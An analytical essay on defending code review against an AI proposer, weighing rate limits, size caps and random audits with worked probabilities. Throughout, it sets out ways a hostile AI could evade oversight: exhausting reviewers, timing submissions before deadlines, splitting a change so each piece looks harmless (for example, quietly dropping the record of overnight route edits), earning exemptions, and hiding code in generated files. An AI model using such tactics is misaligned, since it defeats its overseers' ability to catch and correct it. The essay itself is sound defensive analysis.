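Science funders have also had to deal with too many submissions. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would accept at most six grant applications per investigator per calendar year, after one investigator had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Rejected applications still use up part of the year's allowance, and resubmissions count toward the six, so the NIH cap restricts repeated attempts. GitHub's cap does not, because a rejected pull request immediately stops counting toward the limit.

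The evidence that GitHub's limits help consists of testimonials from three maintainers, which GitHub chose for its own announcement. One, from the AI project AutoGPT, said the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again. Another, from the software installer Homebrew, said it let the project keep accepting outside work at a level its maintainers could cope with. The third was glad to have a ready-made tool but described no result. GitHub gave no figures for review time, backlog or missed faults before and after a project set a limit. The AutoGPT comment suggests that reviewers who expect fewer worthless submissions may read each one more willingly, an effect that calculations of reviewer fatigue leave out.

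### What a limit of 25 a day gains

Suppose that without a limit, the van company's AI system would send 100 changes a day, and the last one is harmful. By the time the engineer reaches it, she is at the lowest point on the assumed curve, and the change passes 80% of the time. With a limit of 25 changes a day, she is still fresh when she reaches the last one, and the chance that the harmful change passes falls to 20%.

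The drawback is equally large. The limit cuts 100 changes a day to 25, and if nearly all were legitimate, the company loses three-quarters of its throughput. Some of the lost changes would have been reviewed poorly anyway, because the engineer would have had only a one-in-five chance of noticing harm in each of the last 46. To review all 100 without that loss of accuracy, the company would need four engineers with her capacity.

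A looser limit might suit a team whose floods of changes are mostly submitted in good faith. Raising the limit from 25 to 40 changes a day increases throughput by 60%, and a harmful change at a random position in the review order then passes 26% of the time instead of 20%. But it passes 50% of the time if the proposer can arrange for it to be reviewed last. Shuffling the day's changes before review would stop the proposer from choosing the position and add little work, provided that the changes don't depend on one another.

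### Repeated attempts

A limit makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but a proposer that can keep trying will probably succeed eventually, as with login prompts. If each harmful change independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 67% over five attempts and 99% over 20. A limit of 25 changes a day barely slows a proposer that faces no consequences, because five harmful changes would use only a fifth of one day's allowance.

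If the first catch ends the proposer's access, its total chance of success stays at 20% however many changes it had planned, because a failed first attempt rules out a second. If access ended only at the third catch, the chance would be about 49%.

Rate limits and penalties for being caught also strengthen each other. Without a limit, a proposer could exhaust the engineer and then risk its access on one change with an 80% chance of passing review. The change would usually get through before the proposer was caught and lost its access.

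In practice, attempts aren't fully independent. An engineer who has just rejected a change that deletes an audit record will probably look harder at the next change to the logs, which lowers the chance that a later harmful change gets through. If she explains each rejection in detail, the proposer may learn what she looks for, which raises that chance. She may also mistake a harmful change for an ordinary bug and ask for a correction, and the proposer then keeps its access. Cutting off every proposer at its first rejection would prevent this, but it would soon leave the company without contributors, because honest changes often fail review. The appropriate penalties depend on how reliably reviewers can tell harmful changes from honest mistakes.

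### How a proposer might adapt

A limit on the number of changes gives proposers a reason to make each one larger. Twenty-five pull requests of 1,000 lines each would stay within the limit but leave the engineer 25,000 lines to read. The company could also cap the size of each change, or set the daily limit in lines instead. Either measure would slow honest work that makes sense only as a whole, such as renaming a function throughout a program.

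A per-account limit gives people a reason to open more accounts. Counting an agent's submissions against its user removes part of this incentive, but only if the platform knows who that user is. GitHub also acknowledges that a cap within one repository doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of them, and it is considering controls that work across projects. A company can fairly easily give all the AI systems it runs a single shared allowance, but an open-source project would have to verify its contributors' identities, which burdens volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous.

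Capping the whole queue prevents a hostile proposer from using extra accounts to exhaust the reviewer. But the proposer could still shut out everyone else for the day by submitting 25 trivial changes early in the morning. The team can prevent this by reserving places for each contributor. Some of those places will go unused while other contributors wait, so throughput will fall a little further.

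Timing is harder to control. A proposer that stays within 25 changes a day may still gain by submitting all of them in the last hour before a release, when the engineer would have under two and a half minutes for each. An hourly limit helps, as does sending her changes only as fast as she can review them, or closing the queue to routine work before a deadline. These measures also delay urgent repairs. If the company exempts emergencies, proposers gain a reason to describe their changes as urgent. Assigning emergencies to a separate reviewer would reduce that danger, but the reviewer would have to be available at short notice.

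### Exemptions for trusted contributors

According to Chiang, GitHub added rules on October 28, 2026 that automatically exempt users from the limit if their accounts are old enough or if they have had a certain number of pull requests merged in the repository. Maintainers therefore don't have to manage a bypass list by hand. However, an adaptive proposer can work toward either exemption, by waiting for an account to age or by sending good changes until enough are merged.

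The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, is the hard case for such exemptions. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in late 2021 and became a maintainer over the next two years. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases containing hidden code that could have let its author take control of affected computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on his machine had become about half a second slower.

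A rate limit on newcomers would hardly have affected the XZ Utils attack. Jia Tan didn't need to submit a flood of changes and, by the time of the attack, could publish releases directly. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged releases and not in the public repository, where a reviewer might have read it. Exhaustion still played a part, though not through the volume of changes. The project's long-standing maintainer, Lasse Collin, was working unpaid with little time and had mentioned problems with his mental health. Several accounts complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to share control, and a cap on pull requests would not have limited those emails. Investigators have suspected that these accounts were part of the same operation.

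Chiang argues more broadly that closing off outside contributions deals with volume but doesn't solve the problem of trust. He points out that the malicious releases in the Shai-Hulud worm, another attack on shared software, also came from trusted developers' accounts. This is a convincing argument against treating rate limits as a complete security measure, but it doesn't show that they fail to prevent reviewer fatigue.

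One response is to raise the limit for trusted contributors without removing it. A contributor with a good record might be allowed ten open changes and a newcomer two, with every change still needing someone else's approval. Choinière's empty bypass list is stricter, although GitHub's cap would still not restrain a hijacked account with write access. Under either approach, the people who do most of the work have to wait more often. A project like xz has a more basic problem, because the approval rule requires a second person, and the one who volunteered was the attacker. An AI system's good record can also become outdated without anyone noticing, since its developer may replace the underlying model while the account stays the same.

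### The burden on honest newcomers

As a project grants more exemptions, its regular contributors wait less, but the limit increasingly becomes a rule for newcomers. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the AI contribution policies of 67 open-source projects and identified 12 strategies, including controlling the size of the queue. Jaeger, a tool for following requests through large software systems, limits how many pull requests new contributors can have open, and its maintainers may put the excess on hold or close it. Yang and colleagues conclude that such rules protect maintainers' time by moving delay and inconvenience onto contributors, especially newcomers. They read the policies but did not test whether the rules worked or how evenly maintainers enforced them.

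The burden on newcomers depends on the form of the limit. Most newcomers send few changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which casual contributors made up nearly half of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the commits, or saved sets of edits. A per-person cap of 20, or even two, doesn't affect someone with one correction to offer. A limit on the whole queue could, because a flood of changes from others may fill it first. Barring outsiders affects every newcomer. GitHub introduced an option to do this in February 2026, and one developer quoted by Visual Studio Magazine said it would "gatekeep new members". Others in the discussion replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse outside work.

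The surge in submissions that leads projects to adopt limits may already be hurting newcomers. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and others, which estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was about 18% lower than it would have been without the rise of AI-generated contributions. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of any limit, but it does mean that accepting unlimited submissions doesn't guarantee newcomers a fair review, since a good first contribution can get lost among hundreds of poor ones.

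Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people who review code and found that 78% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. But the reviewers suggested two other remedies more often than limits. Of 171 usable suggestions for new team rules, 63 were for clearer rules on when AI-written work was acceptable, 57 were for requiring evidence suited to the type of change, such as a plan for reversing a database update, and 30 were for controls on volume or the queue. If they suspected that a newcomer had sent an AI-written pull request without much thought, 56% would hold off reviewing it and ask the person to show that they understood it, and 13% would close it because it looked like unedited AI output.

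The reviewers also cared more about how a newcomer behaved than about reputation. Of these reviewers, 82% rated a professional response to first comments as highly or extremely influential, and 81% said the same of testing evidence, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. People may act differently with 40 pull requests waiting than they say they would on a questionnaire, but these answers suggest that a project could raise a newcomer's limit after one well-handled review instead of waiting for the account to reach a certain age. Both an honest beginner and a patient attacker could earn the higher limit within days, which is a reason to keep it within what reviewers can examine carefully.

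## Caps on the size of a single change

A rate limit doesn't limit the length of each change, so the van company may also want a size cap, which blocks any single change above a fixed size. The company then has to decide how to measure size and where to set the cap.

Existing practice offers little guidance on where to set a cap. Most open-source projects set no fixed upper bound, according to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). Of the four projects' guidelines quoted in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), only Linux's give a number, 100 lines. They also ask contributors to put each logical change in a separate patch. The Chromium browser project asks only for "a reasonable size to review".

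### Lines, files, components and purposes

Lines are the easiest thing to count, but the number of lines can be a very poor measure of how hard a change is to review. Suppose that only dispatchers may edit routes, and a pull request changes the one line that checks this permission so that drivers pass the check too. To review that line, an engineer has to know which pages rely on the check and what a driver could do on each. Another pull request uses an automatic tool to rename "depot" to "hub" throughout the program, which changes 2,000 lines. The engineer could rerun the tool, compare the results and finish in minutes. A cap of 200 lines would block the rename and allow the permission change.

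Reviewers seem to miss faults like the one in the permission check. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in which developers of Google's Chromium OS spotted a security defect with 374 reviews that let one through. Of the 66 access control defects, 58 had escaped. Reviewers had caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which can be recognized from the line itself. The researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately, so 58 out of 66 is not a general miss rate, but the sampling is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two kinds. Defects that required understanding more of the surrounding code were more likely to escape. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites similar evidence from three other projects, where reviewers asked, among other things, about the context into which a change would fit.

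Counting files has much the same weakness as counting lines. The rename might touch 300 files, while a complete rewrite of the route planner might change only one. Counting components, the separate parts of a program, comes closer to measuring how much a reviewer has to know. But a small edit to a shared date function touches one component and affects every other component that uses it, while a new translation of the word "Save" might touch a dozen and affect almost nothing.

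In the Chromium OS data, the number of directories (folders) a change touched was the strongest predictor of whether reviewers caught its security defect, and they missed more defects when the number was high. The researchers left the number of lines changed out of their model because it was so closely correlated with the number of directories, so the result doesn't clearly support capping directories instead of lines.

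The number of purposes a change serves is probably the best guide to how hard it is to review, since the engineer has to check that the code achieves each purpose and does nothing else. But no program can count purposes reliably. "Tidy up logging" might describe one purpose or three, and the proposer writes the description. A workable compromise is to enforce a line cap automatically and let reviewers send back any change that seems to do two unrelated jobs.

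### Do reviewers read large changes less carefully?

The argument for a size cap assumes that reviewers read large changes less carefully than small ones, and that they will read a large change more carefully if it is split into smaller ones. If both assumptions are true, a cap should raise the catch rate.

The best-known figures supporting the first premise come from a SmartBear study of 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. SmartBear finished the study in May 2006 and described it in an article on CM Crossroads. When a review covered more than 200 lines, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines. SmartBear recommended reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, with 400 as the absolute maximum. It had a commercial interest in the results because it sold the review software that Cisco used. It also did the analysis itself and left the statistical methods out of the article.

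SmartBear also didn't know how many defects each change contained. Large changes may include more routine code with fewer mistakes, in which case reviewers would find fewer defects per line even if they read every line equally well. Still, independent researchers have reached similar conclusions about size. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* cites a 2017 study by dos Santos and Nunes, in which larger patches did worse on every measure of review effectiveness, and a 2019 study by Baum and others, in which reviewers were more effective on smaller changes.

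An experiment with planted faults avoids SmartBear's problem, because the researchers know what there is to find. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change with five files of 44 to 63 lines each. One file contained a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. When this file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found the fault. When it came last, 18 of 50 did, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower. A second fault, a missing "break" statement, was found by 26 of 50 reviewers when it was in the first file and 24 of 56 when it was in the last, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

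Everyone in this experiment reviewed the same amount of code, so it tested the effect of a file's position rather than the size of the change. It still suggests why size might matter, because if attention declines during a review, a longer change has more files that reviewers reach with little attention left. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. But the change was only about 250 lines, so a cap at SmartBear's maximum of 400 wouldn't remove the effect.

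Most participants also believed that a file's position had not affected them, which is a reason not to rely on reviewers' own sense of their thoroughness. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so whoever names the files influences which ones come last. Showing files in random order, or putting the riskiest first, would remove the proposer's influence without slowing anyone down much.

Records of real reviews show a similar decline in attention. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) estimates that each additional file in a pull request lowers any given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, but together with the experiments, these findings make the first premise fairly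 convincing.

### Do reviewers read the pieces better?

The second premise has weaker support. Studies that compare small changes with large ones usually compare different pieces of work, whereas a cap splits one piece of work into several changes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested such a split directly with 28 developers and students. Half reviewed a single pull request that combined a new feature with a reorganization of existing code, and the other half reviewed the same work as two pull requests. The second group raised fewer false alarms but found no more defects.

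The experiment had 14 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It also split work only in two, which is milder than what a strict cap would require. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues cite, was more encouraging. Students did better on review tasks when the researchers had separated unrelated changes, and took about as long. Fewer false alarms would also help, since each one delays a legitimate change.

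Very small changes may even be harder to judge. Rahman, Codabux and Roy analyzed 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to alter each file fixed a bug in it. The rate was highest for files in pull requests with two or three files (over 60%) and those with 20 or more (over 59%), compared with 35% for those with ten. The researchers suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context.

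Their measure of bugs is crude, however. It looks for words such as "fix" and "error" in programmers' notes on their edits, leaves out files that nobody changed again, and classes 57% of the remaining files as buggy. Programmers may also send many small pull requests to files that already cause problems. The result is still a reason not to assume that smaller changes are always safer, though it doesn't show that ten files is the ideal size. On this evidence, a cap that blocks changes of several thousand lines is much easier to defend than one that limits every change to 50 lines.

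Reviewers see large changes as a growing problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. In the survey, 47% said they ran into overly large pull requests at least half the time. 60% said this had become more common since people began writing code with AI, while 13% said it had become rarer. Only 18% had used or seen a rule that blocked pull requests over a certain size or complexity, but 11% of all respondents placed it among the two most helpful strategies they had encountered, so most people who knew such a rule seem to have liked it. The survey didn't measure whether reviewers caught more faults under such a rule.

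### Splitting a harmful change

Under a cap of 100 lines, anyone with 1,000 lines of work has to send at least ten changes. This splitting is usually what the team wants. Its effect on the catch rate for harmful work depends on whether each piece looks suspicious on its own.

Suppose the AI system wants to stop recording which routes it altered overnight, and has to delete code in three places to do so. If it sends three pull requests, each contains a visible deletion with little other code around it. If the engineer has a 50% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others, she will reject at least one 87.5% of the time. One rejection is enough to stop the plan if it needs all three deletions, and should also prompt her to recheck the others. But if any single deletion does the damage, the system now has three attempts instead of one, and at least one will get through 87.5% of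 the time.

Other pieces are harmless until someone combines them. One pull request might allow a route to have no depot, which is reasonable for temporary drivers. A later one might skip the overnight record for any route without a depot, because the record requires a depot name. Together they allow the system to alter a route without leaving a record. An engineer who saw both edits in one pull request might have noticed this. With a cap, she may see them two weeks apart, and by then the first is part of the existing program, so the harmful change is harder to catch. The Chromium OS results give some reason to worry about this, since reviewers there were worst at catching defects that depended on code elsewhere.

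The usual reply is to review linked changes together. Linux developers already group changes this way, sending a numbered series of patches with a cover letter that explains the whole. A reviewer can examine each patch separately and then consider what the series does. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents said they had begun grouping related reviews more than before, mainly to avoid switching between subjects.

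Linked review restores the context that the cap removed, but it also brings back much of the reading. If the engineer has to reread all 1,000 lines as one unit, the cap has only added work. It takes less work to approve the pieces individually, hold them back until the last one is ready, and then check their combined effect. For the routing system, that could mean running tests on the finished version and listing every action that is no longer recorded.

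Someone also has to decide which changes are linked, and a proposer with something to hide has no reason to declare the links. Software can link changes that edit the same files or call the same functions, but in a busy program this might connect nearly everything. Linking only changes made within a short period would connect fewer of them, but it gives the proposer a reason to wait between changes. Newman and colleagues heard about one team that already had several interdependent pull requests open at once, which made it impossible to know what merging any one of them would do. Splitting a change also affects the chance that a random deep audit selects some part of it, so an audit rule has to specify whether it selects single pieces or whole series.

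### Bunching just below the cap

When a rule applies only above a threshold, people tend to submit things just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech policy that let officials choose which firms could compete for public contracts below certain values. After the thresholds took effect, contracts clustered just below them. Those contracts were also more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners, which suggests that at least some officials wanted the discretion for bad reasons.

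American law on cash deposits addresses splitting directly. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, counting all of a customer's transactions in a business day together. Dividing a deposit to avoid a report is a crime known as structuring, even if the money is legal. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still show that the person meant to evade the report. The law has also hurt honest people. In 2014, after criticism for seizing the accounts of small businesses, the Internal Revenue Service said it would generally stop pursuing such cases when the money came from a legal source.

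The banking rule of adding up a customer's deposits suits code review better than the law against splitting deposits to avoid reporting. Bank customers aren't required to make small deposits, but contributors under a size cap are required to make small changes, so punishing them for splitting a change would punish them for following the cap. A project can add up related changes and review the total more closely without judging anyone's motives.

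To detect bunching in its own queue, the van company would need to know what sizes to expect without the cap. It could use its records from before the cap, or fit a smooth curve to the sizes well away from the cap. Suppose that 40 of the last 1,000 changes before a 100-line cap had between 91 and 100 lines, and 130 of the first 1,000 after it did. Random variation would rarely move the count by more than about 12, so the cap has clearly altered what people send. The company couldn't tell from this result which 90 or so changes are the extra ones, or why anyone sent them.

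Bunching by one proposer is much harder to detect. In a set of 50 changes, the company would expect about two in that range, and five or more would turn up by chance about one time in 20. A general shift in sizes could also mislead the company, for example if a new AI model writes longer code. Even clear bunching would show only that the cap is affecting people's behavior. To find harmful splitting, the company would also have to look for signs such as clusters of changes to the same code whose descriptions don't mention one another, or a high rate of later faults just below the cap. Palguta and Pertold made a similar second check when they looked at who won the contracts.

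*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested for splitting at a software company that aimed to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, a target that rewards people for dividing their work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. This is good evidence against widespread splitting, though AI tools may have lengthened changes enough to hide some of it. The study describes no size cap at the company, so we can infer little from the result about how people would respond to one.

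### The cost in reviewing time

Every review has a fixed cost. The engineer has to open the pull request, read the description, recall how that part of the program works and record a decision, however short the change is. Suppose that this takes 10 minutes and that reading takes 1 minute per 10 lines. If L lines of work arrive in n pieces, the total time in minutes is

10n + L/10

One change of 1,000 lines takes 110 minutes, and ten changes of 100 lines take 200.

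| Size cap in lines | Pieces needed for 1,000 lines | Minutes to review them all | Lines reviewed in four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 300 | 800 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 200 | 5 | 150 | 1,600 |
| 500 | 2 | 120 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 110 | about 2,180 |

Lowering the cap from 1,000 lines to 100 reduces how much code the reviewer can cover in four hours by about 45%. A manager who counts approvals might think she was reviewing more, because she would approve 12 changes in that time instead of two. With a size cap in force, managers have to measure throughput by finished pieces of work, because splitting the same work into more changes raises the number of approvals.

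The fixed time per change matters less when reviewers read slowly. The figures above assume 600 lines an hour, three times the speed recommended in the studies of haste. At 200 lines an hour, the single large change would take 310 minutes and the ten small ones 400, so splitting adds 29% instead of 82%.

The company could instead leave the change whole and have the engineer use the extra 90 minutes to read it more slowly. By Paulk's estimate, the slower pace would be associated with a rise of roughly three to six percentage points in the share of defects found. That gain is modest, but a cap should at least match it to justify the extra time, and nobody seems to have compared the two.

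### Size and number together

A size cap encourages more changes, just as a rate limit encourages larger ones. Either limit alone leaves the total volume unbounded. If the company accepts at most n changes a day and at most s lines in each, the total can't exceed n × s lines a day. For example, a limit of 25 changes with a cap of 100 lines allows up to 2,500 lines a day.

The engineer would need 500 minutes to review all of that, more than an eight-hour day. If she has four hours, the company could accept 12 changes of 100 lines or 8 changes of 200. The larger changes let through a third more code, but each one is longer to read. Two pairs of limits that allow the same total number of lines can also require very different amounts of review time. Ten changes of 250 lines take 350 minutes, while 250 changes of ten lines take 2,750.

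When a rate limit and a size cap both apply, even an honest proposer has an incentive to make every change as large as the cap allows. Combining two unrelated corrections in one pull request uses less of the daily limit, but it makes the pull request harder to understand and breaks any rule that each change must have a single purpose.

The company could reduce this incentive by setting the allowance in estimated minutes. With 240 minutes a day, each change would use 10 minutes plus 1 for every 10 lines. Splitting a 1,000-line change into ten equal pieces would then use 200 minutes instead of 110, leaving the proposer less room for other work. Two short corrections would still use slightly less of the allowance as one pull request, but sending them separately would no longer use up a scarce place. The company would still need the size cap, because a single change of 2,300 lines would fit within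 the day's 240 minutes. The estimate would also share the weakness of counting lines, since it would allow little more than 10 minutes for the permission check.

### Changes that have to be large

Some changes are hard to split. A migration, which moves a program to a new database or library, may leave the program broken until every part has moved. Generated code, which a tool writes from a short description, can run to thousands of lines that no one intends to read. A strict cap would block these changes, so most teams would need to exempt them, but they are also the changes in which a harmful line is hardest to see.

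The simplest method is to exempt any file with a label such as "generated". GitHub already lets a project mark files this way and hides their contents on the review page unless the reviewer opens them. This saves a lot of scrolling, but it also gives a proposer an incentive to get its code into marked files. The list of marked files is usually in the repository, where a pull request can change it. Files that people can't read are a related danger. Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was hidden in compressed test files, for which a line count is meaningless.

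A safer method is to review the script that makes the change, then run it to reproduce the result. For the rename from "depot" to "hub", the proposer could submit a 40-line script. The engineer would review it in about 14 minutes, and the company's own computer would run it and apply the output. Reading the 2,000 altered lines would take her 210 minutes, and she might miss a single edit that didn't belong. This method works only if the script gives the same result every time and the reviewer understands it. If an AI system edits 2,000 lines directly, there is no script to rerun, so the company could require the system to write one for repetitive work.

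Many migrations can proceed in stages. The programmers add the new database beside the old one, move the parts of the program across one at a time, and delete the old database at the end. Each stage leaves the program working and can stay under the cap. But the migration takes longer, and the team has to maintain two systems until it is finished. As with any series of small changes, someone could also spread a harmful change across the stages so that each looks harmless separately. Someone should therefore review the plan at the start and the combined result before the old database is deleted.

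The company can set aside time for any large changes that remain. At the assumed speed, a 2,000-line change takes up most of a four-hour reviewing day, so the proposer might have to book the day in advance and send nothing else that day. Two engineers could read the files in opposite orders, so that each starts with the files the other reads last. This doubles the reviewing time, which is tolerable for a few changes a year.

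A guide written by the proposer would help the engineers navigate the change, but it could also influence their judgment. In the Cisco study, reviewers found hardly any defects in code that its author had annotated beforehand. SmartBear examined 300 of those reviews and concluded that this was because authors had corrected their own mistakes while writing the notes, not because the notes had made reviewers stop thinking. That explanation is reassuring when the author is an honest colleague, but if the proposer wants a harmful change approved, the engineers would do better to form their own view of the code before reading the proposer's guide.

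## Random deep audits: what a sample can catch

An engineer who reviews a pull request in ten minutes can miss harm hidden in it, even if it's short, but she can't spend half a day on each one. A deep audit is a slower second review. The van company's auditor might run the old and new versions of the program on the same routes, compare everything they record, and trace every part of the program that uses the changed code. The company has time to do this for only a few changes, so it picks them at random, and the share it picks is called the audit rate.

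Deep audits select changes at random, unlike the extra review triggered by a warning sign such as an edit to the login code. A proposer that knows the warning signs can evade that extra review, but it can't avoid the chance of being audited. Deep audits also look for unknown harm in real changes, whereas planted test changes measure how well reviewers catch harm that the team already knows about.

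### Before or after a change takes effect

Auditing a change before it takes effect delays it but allows the auditor to block it, whereas an auditor who checks afterwards can only find the harm and reverse it. If the "tidy up logging" change had been running for ten nights, reversing it would restore the overnight record from then on, but the company might never learn which routes the AI system had altered during that time. Other programmers may also have built on the change by then. *BRA-Audit* (2026), which plans audits for groups of cooperating AI agents, warns that auditing only at the end can force a large rollback, because later steps inherit unchecked results.

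Meta allows for human review both before and after changes take effect. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, an automated system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Some employees' changes can take effect as soon as they pass RADAR's checks, and a person reviews them afterward. Bots' changes wait a set time after passing, during which a person can reject them.

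Delaying every change would also help keep a random selection secret. If the company delayed only the selected changes, the proposer could identify them by the wait and withdraw a harmful one. The wait would not reveal the selection if the company held every change for a day and the auditors finished within that day. The company would still approve as many changes per day, each a day later, but urgent repairs would need another arrangement.

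### How many audits it takes to find a problem

Suppose that a fraction f of all changes would fail a deep audit. A randomly chosen change passes with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen changes all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance P of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of audits needed:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 5% of changes would fail an audit, a 90% chance of finding at least one requires ln 0.10 / ln 0.95 = 44.9 audits, rounded up to 45. Bodkin and colleagues give the same number, and the formula reproduces the rest of their table.

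| Share of items that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI research agents, also calculates that it takes 90 trials to have a 99% chance of seeing an event at least once if it occurs in 5% of trials.

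The length of the list hardly affects the chance of catching a harmful change. If 5% of 500 changes are harmful and the company audits 45, it has about a 91% chance of catching at least one. That is slightly better than the formula gives, because the auditor never picks the same change twice. If all 45 pass, the company can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, which could still leave a dozen harmful changes among the 500.

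The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every failure. An auditor who recognized only half would find failures at a rate of 2.5% instead of 5% and would need 91 audits instead of 45.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues made their table for comprehension audits, in which auditors check whether the people responsible for AI-assisted research understand it. They intend these audits for the leading AI companies, where AI systems now write most of the code. The auditors examine whole contributions, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset, or hundreds of pull requests that together make a system faster.

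The auditors have a budget for the number of audits in a period. They choose many contributions themselves because the work is important or new, or because there are signs nobody has read it. Bodkin and colleagues also want them to choose some at random, since handpicked cases are a poor guide to trends. After studying a contribution they picked themselves, auditors may decide they don't need a meeting to question anyone, and write a short report explaining why. They can't skip the meeting for a contribution selected at random.

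The auditors prepare without telling the contributors, then call them to a meeting on too little notice to cram. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defense. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on, how it fails and how it changed along the way. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer questions. If they learned something only after finishing the work, they have to say so.

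Each important aspect needs at least one person who can answer for it, but no single person has to know everything. Together, these people must understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can.

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap in understanding is enough for a failure. After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company can't release any system that depends on it, even internally, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. The contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and have to roll back earlier releases. The company is not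 allowed to punish individuals for a failure, so they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

These audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of human understanding, and random sampling suits that purpose. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues rely more on warning signs. But the audits aren't designed to expose a hostile proposer. An engineer might explain the whole route planner well without having noticed the line that deletes the overnight record, and someone who put the line there on purpose would understand it.

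The table also assumes that failures are independent, which matters if auditors pick teams first and then sample their work. Suppose ten teams produce equal amounts of work, and one team understands none of its own work. A sample of 22 contributions from the full list would include some of that team's work about 90% of the time. If the auditors instead drew two teams and examined 11 contributions from each, they would find the problem only 20% of the time.

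Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits on real teams, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time.

### When there is only one harmful change

Random audits offer much less protection if the proposer needs to get only one harmful change through. The chance of catching that change is the audit rate times the share of audited harmful changes that the company catches. If the company audits 5% of changes and catches 95% of the harmful ones it audits, it has a 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75% chance of catching this one.

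Deep audits of a random 5% of approved changes add little to ordinary review. Under the fatigue curve assumed for the van company's engineer, she approves a harmful change 20% of the time when fresh and 80% when exhausted. With the audits, the chance that a harmful change gets through falls only to about 19% and 76%. A small chance of discovery might still deter a proposer with a lot to lose, but it doesn't make up for a tired reviewer.

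*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) also concludes that random audits of private datasets work well against widespread problems but poorly against a handful. The next table shows this for changes, again assuming the audit recognizes 95% of the harmful changes it examines.

| Number of harmful changes | Chance of catching at least one at a 5% audit rate | At a 10% audit rate | At a 20% audit rate |
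|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 22% | 39% | 65% |
| 10 | 39% | 63% | 88% |
| 50 | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The 95% is an assumption, and an audit's catch rate depends on how thorough it is. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers looked for planted defects in AI-written drafts. They caught 32% with one lookup per draft, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each figure comes from only 25 drafts. The reviewers could also confirm whether a line was wrong by looking it up, which is seldom so easy with code.

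A harmful change that reaches an audit has already gotten past one reviewer, so it is probably harder to recognize than average. A second reviewer who reads the same code and description may well make the same mistake. The extra time is better spent on checks the first reviewer didn't make, such as running the program and comparing its records.

### Splitting and the chance of an audit

Splitting a harmful change into pieces can make random audits much more likely to catch it. At a 10% audit rate and a 95% catch rate, an unsplit harmful change has a 9.5% chance of being caught. If the proposer splits it into ten pieces, and an auditor would recognize any one of them as harmful, the chance rises to 1 − 0.905¹⁰, or about 63%. In this case, a size cap that forces proposers to split their work makes random audits more effective.

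Random audits are less likely to catch a harmful change when it is split into pieces that look harmless on their own. In an earlier example, one change allowed routes without a depot and another skipped the overnight record for such routes. At a 10% audit rate, both changes would be selected only 1% of the time, and the auditor would still have to connect them. If the harm were visible only in ten pieces together, separate audits would hardly ever reveal it.

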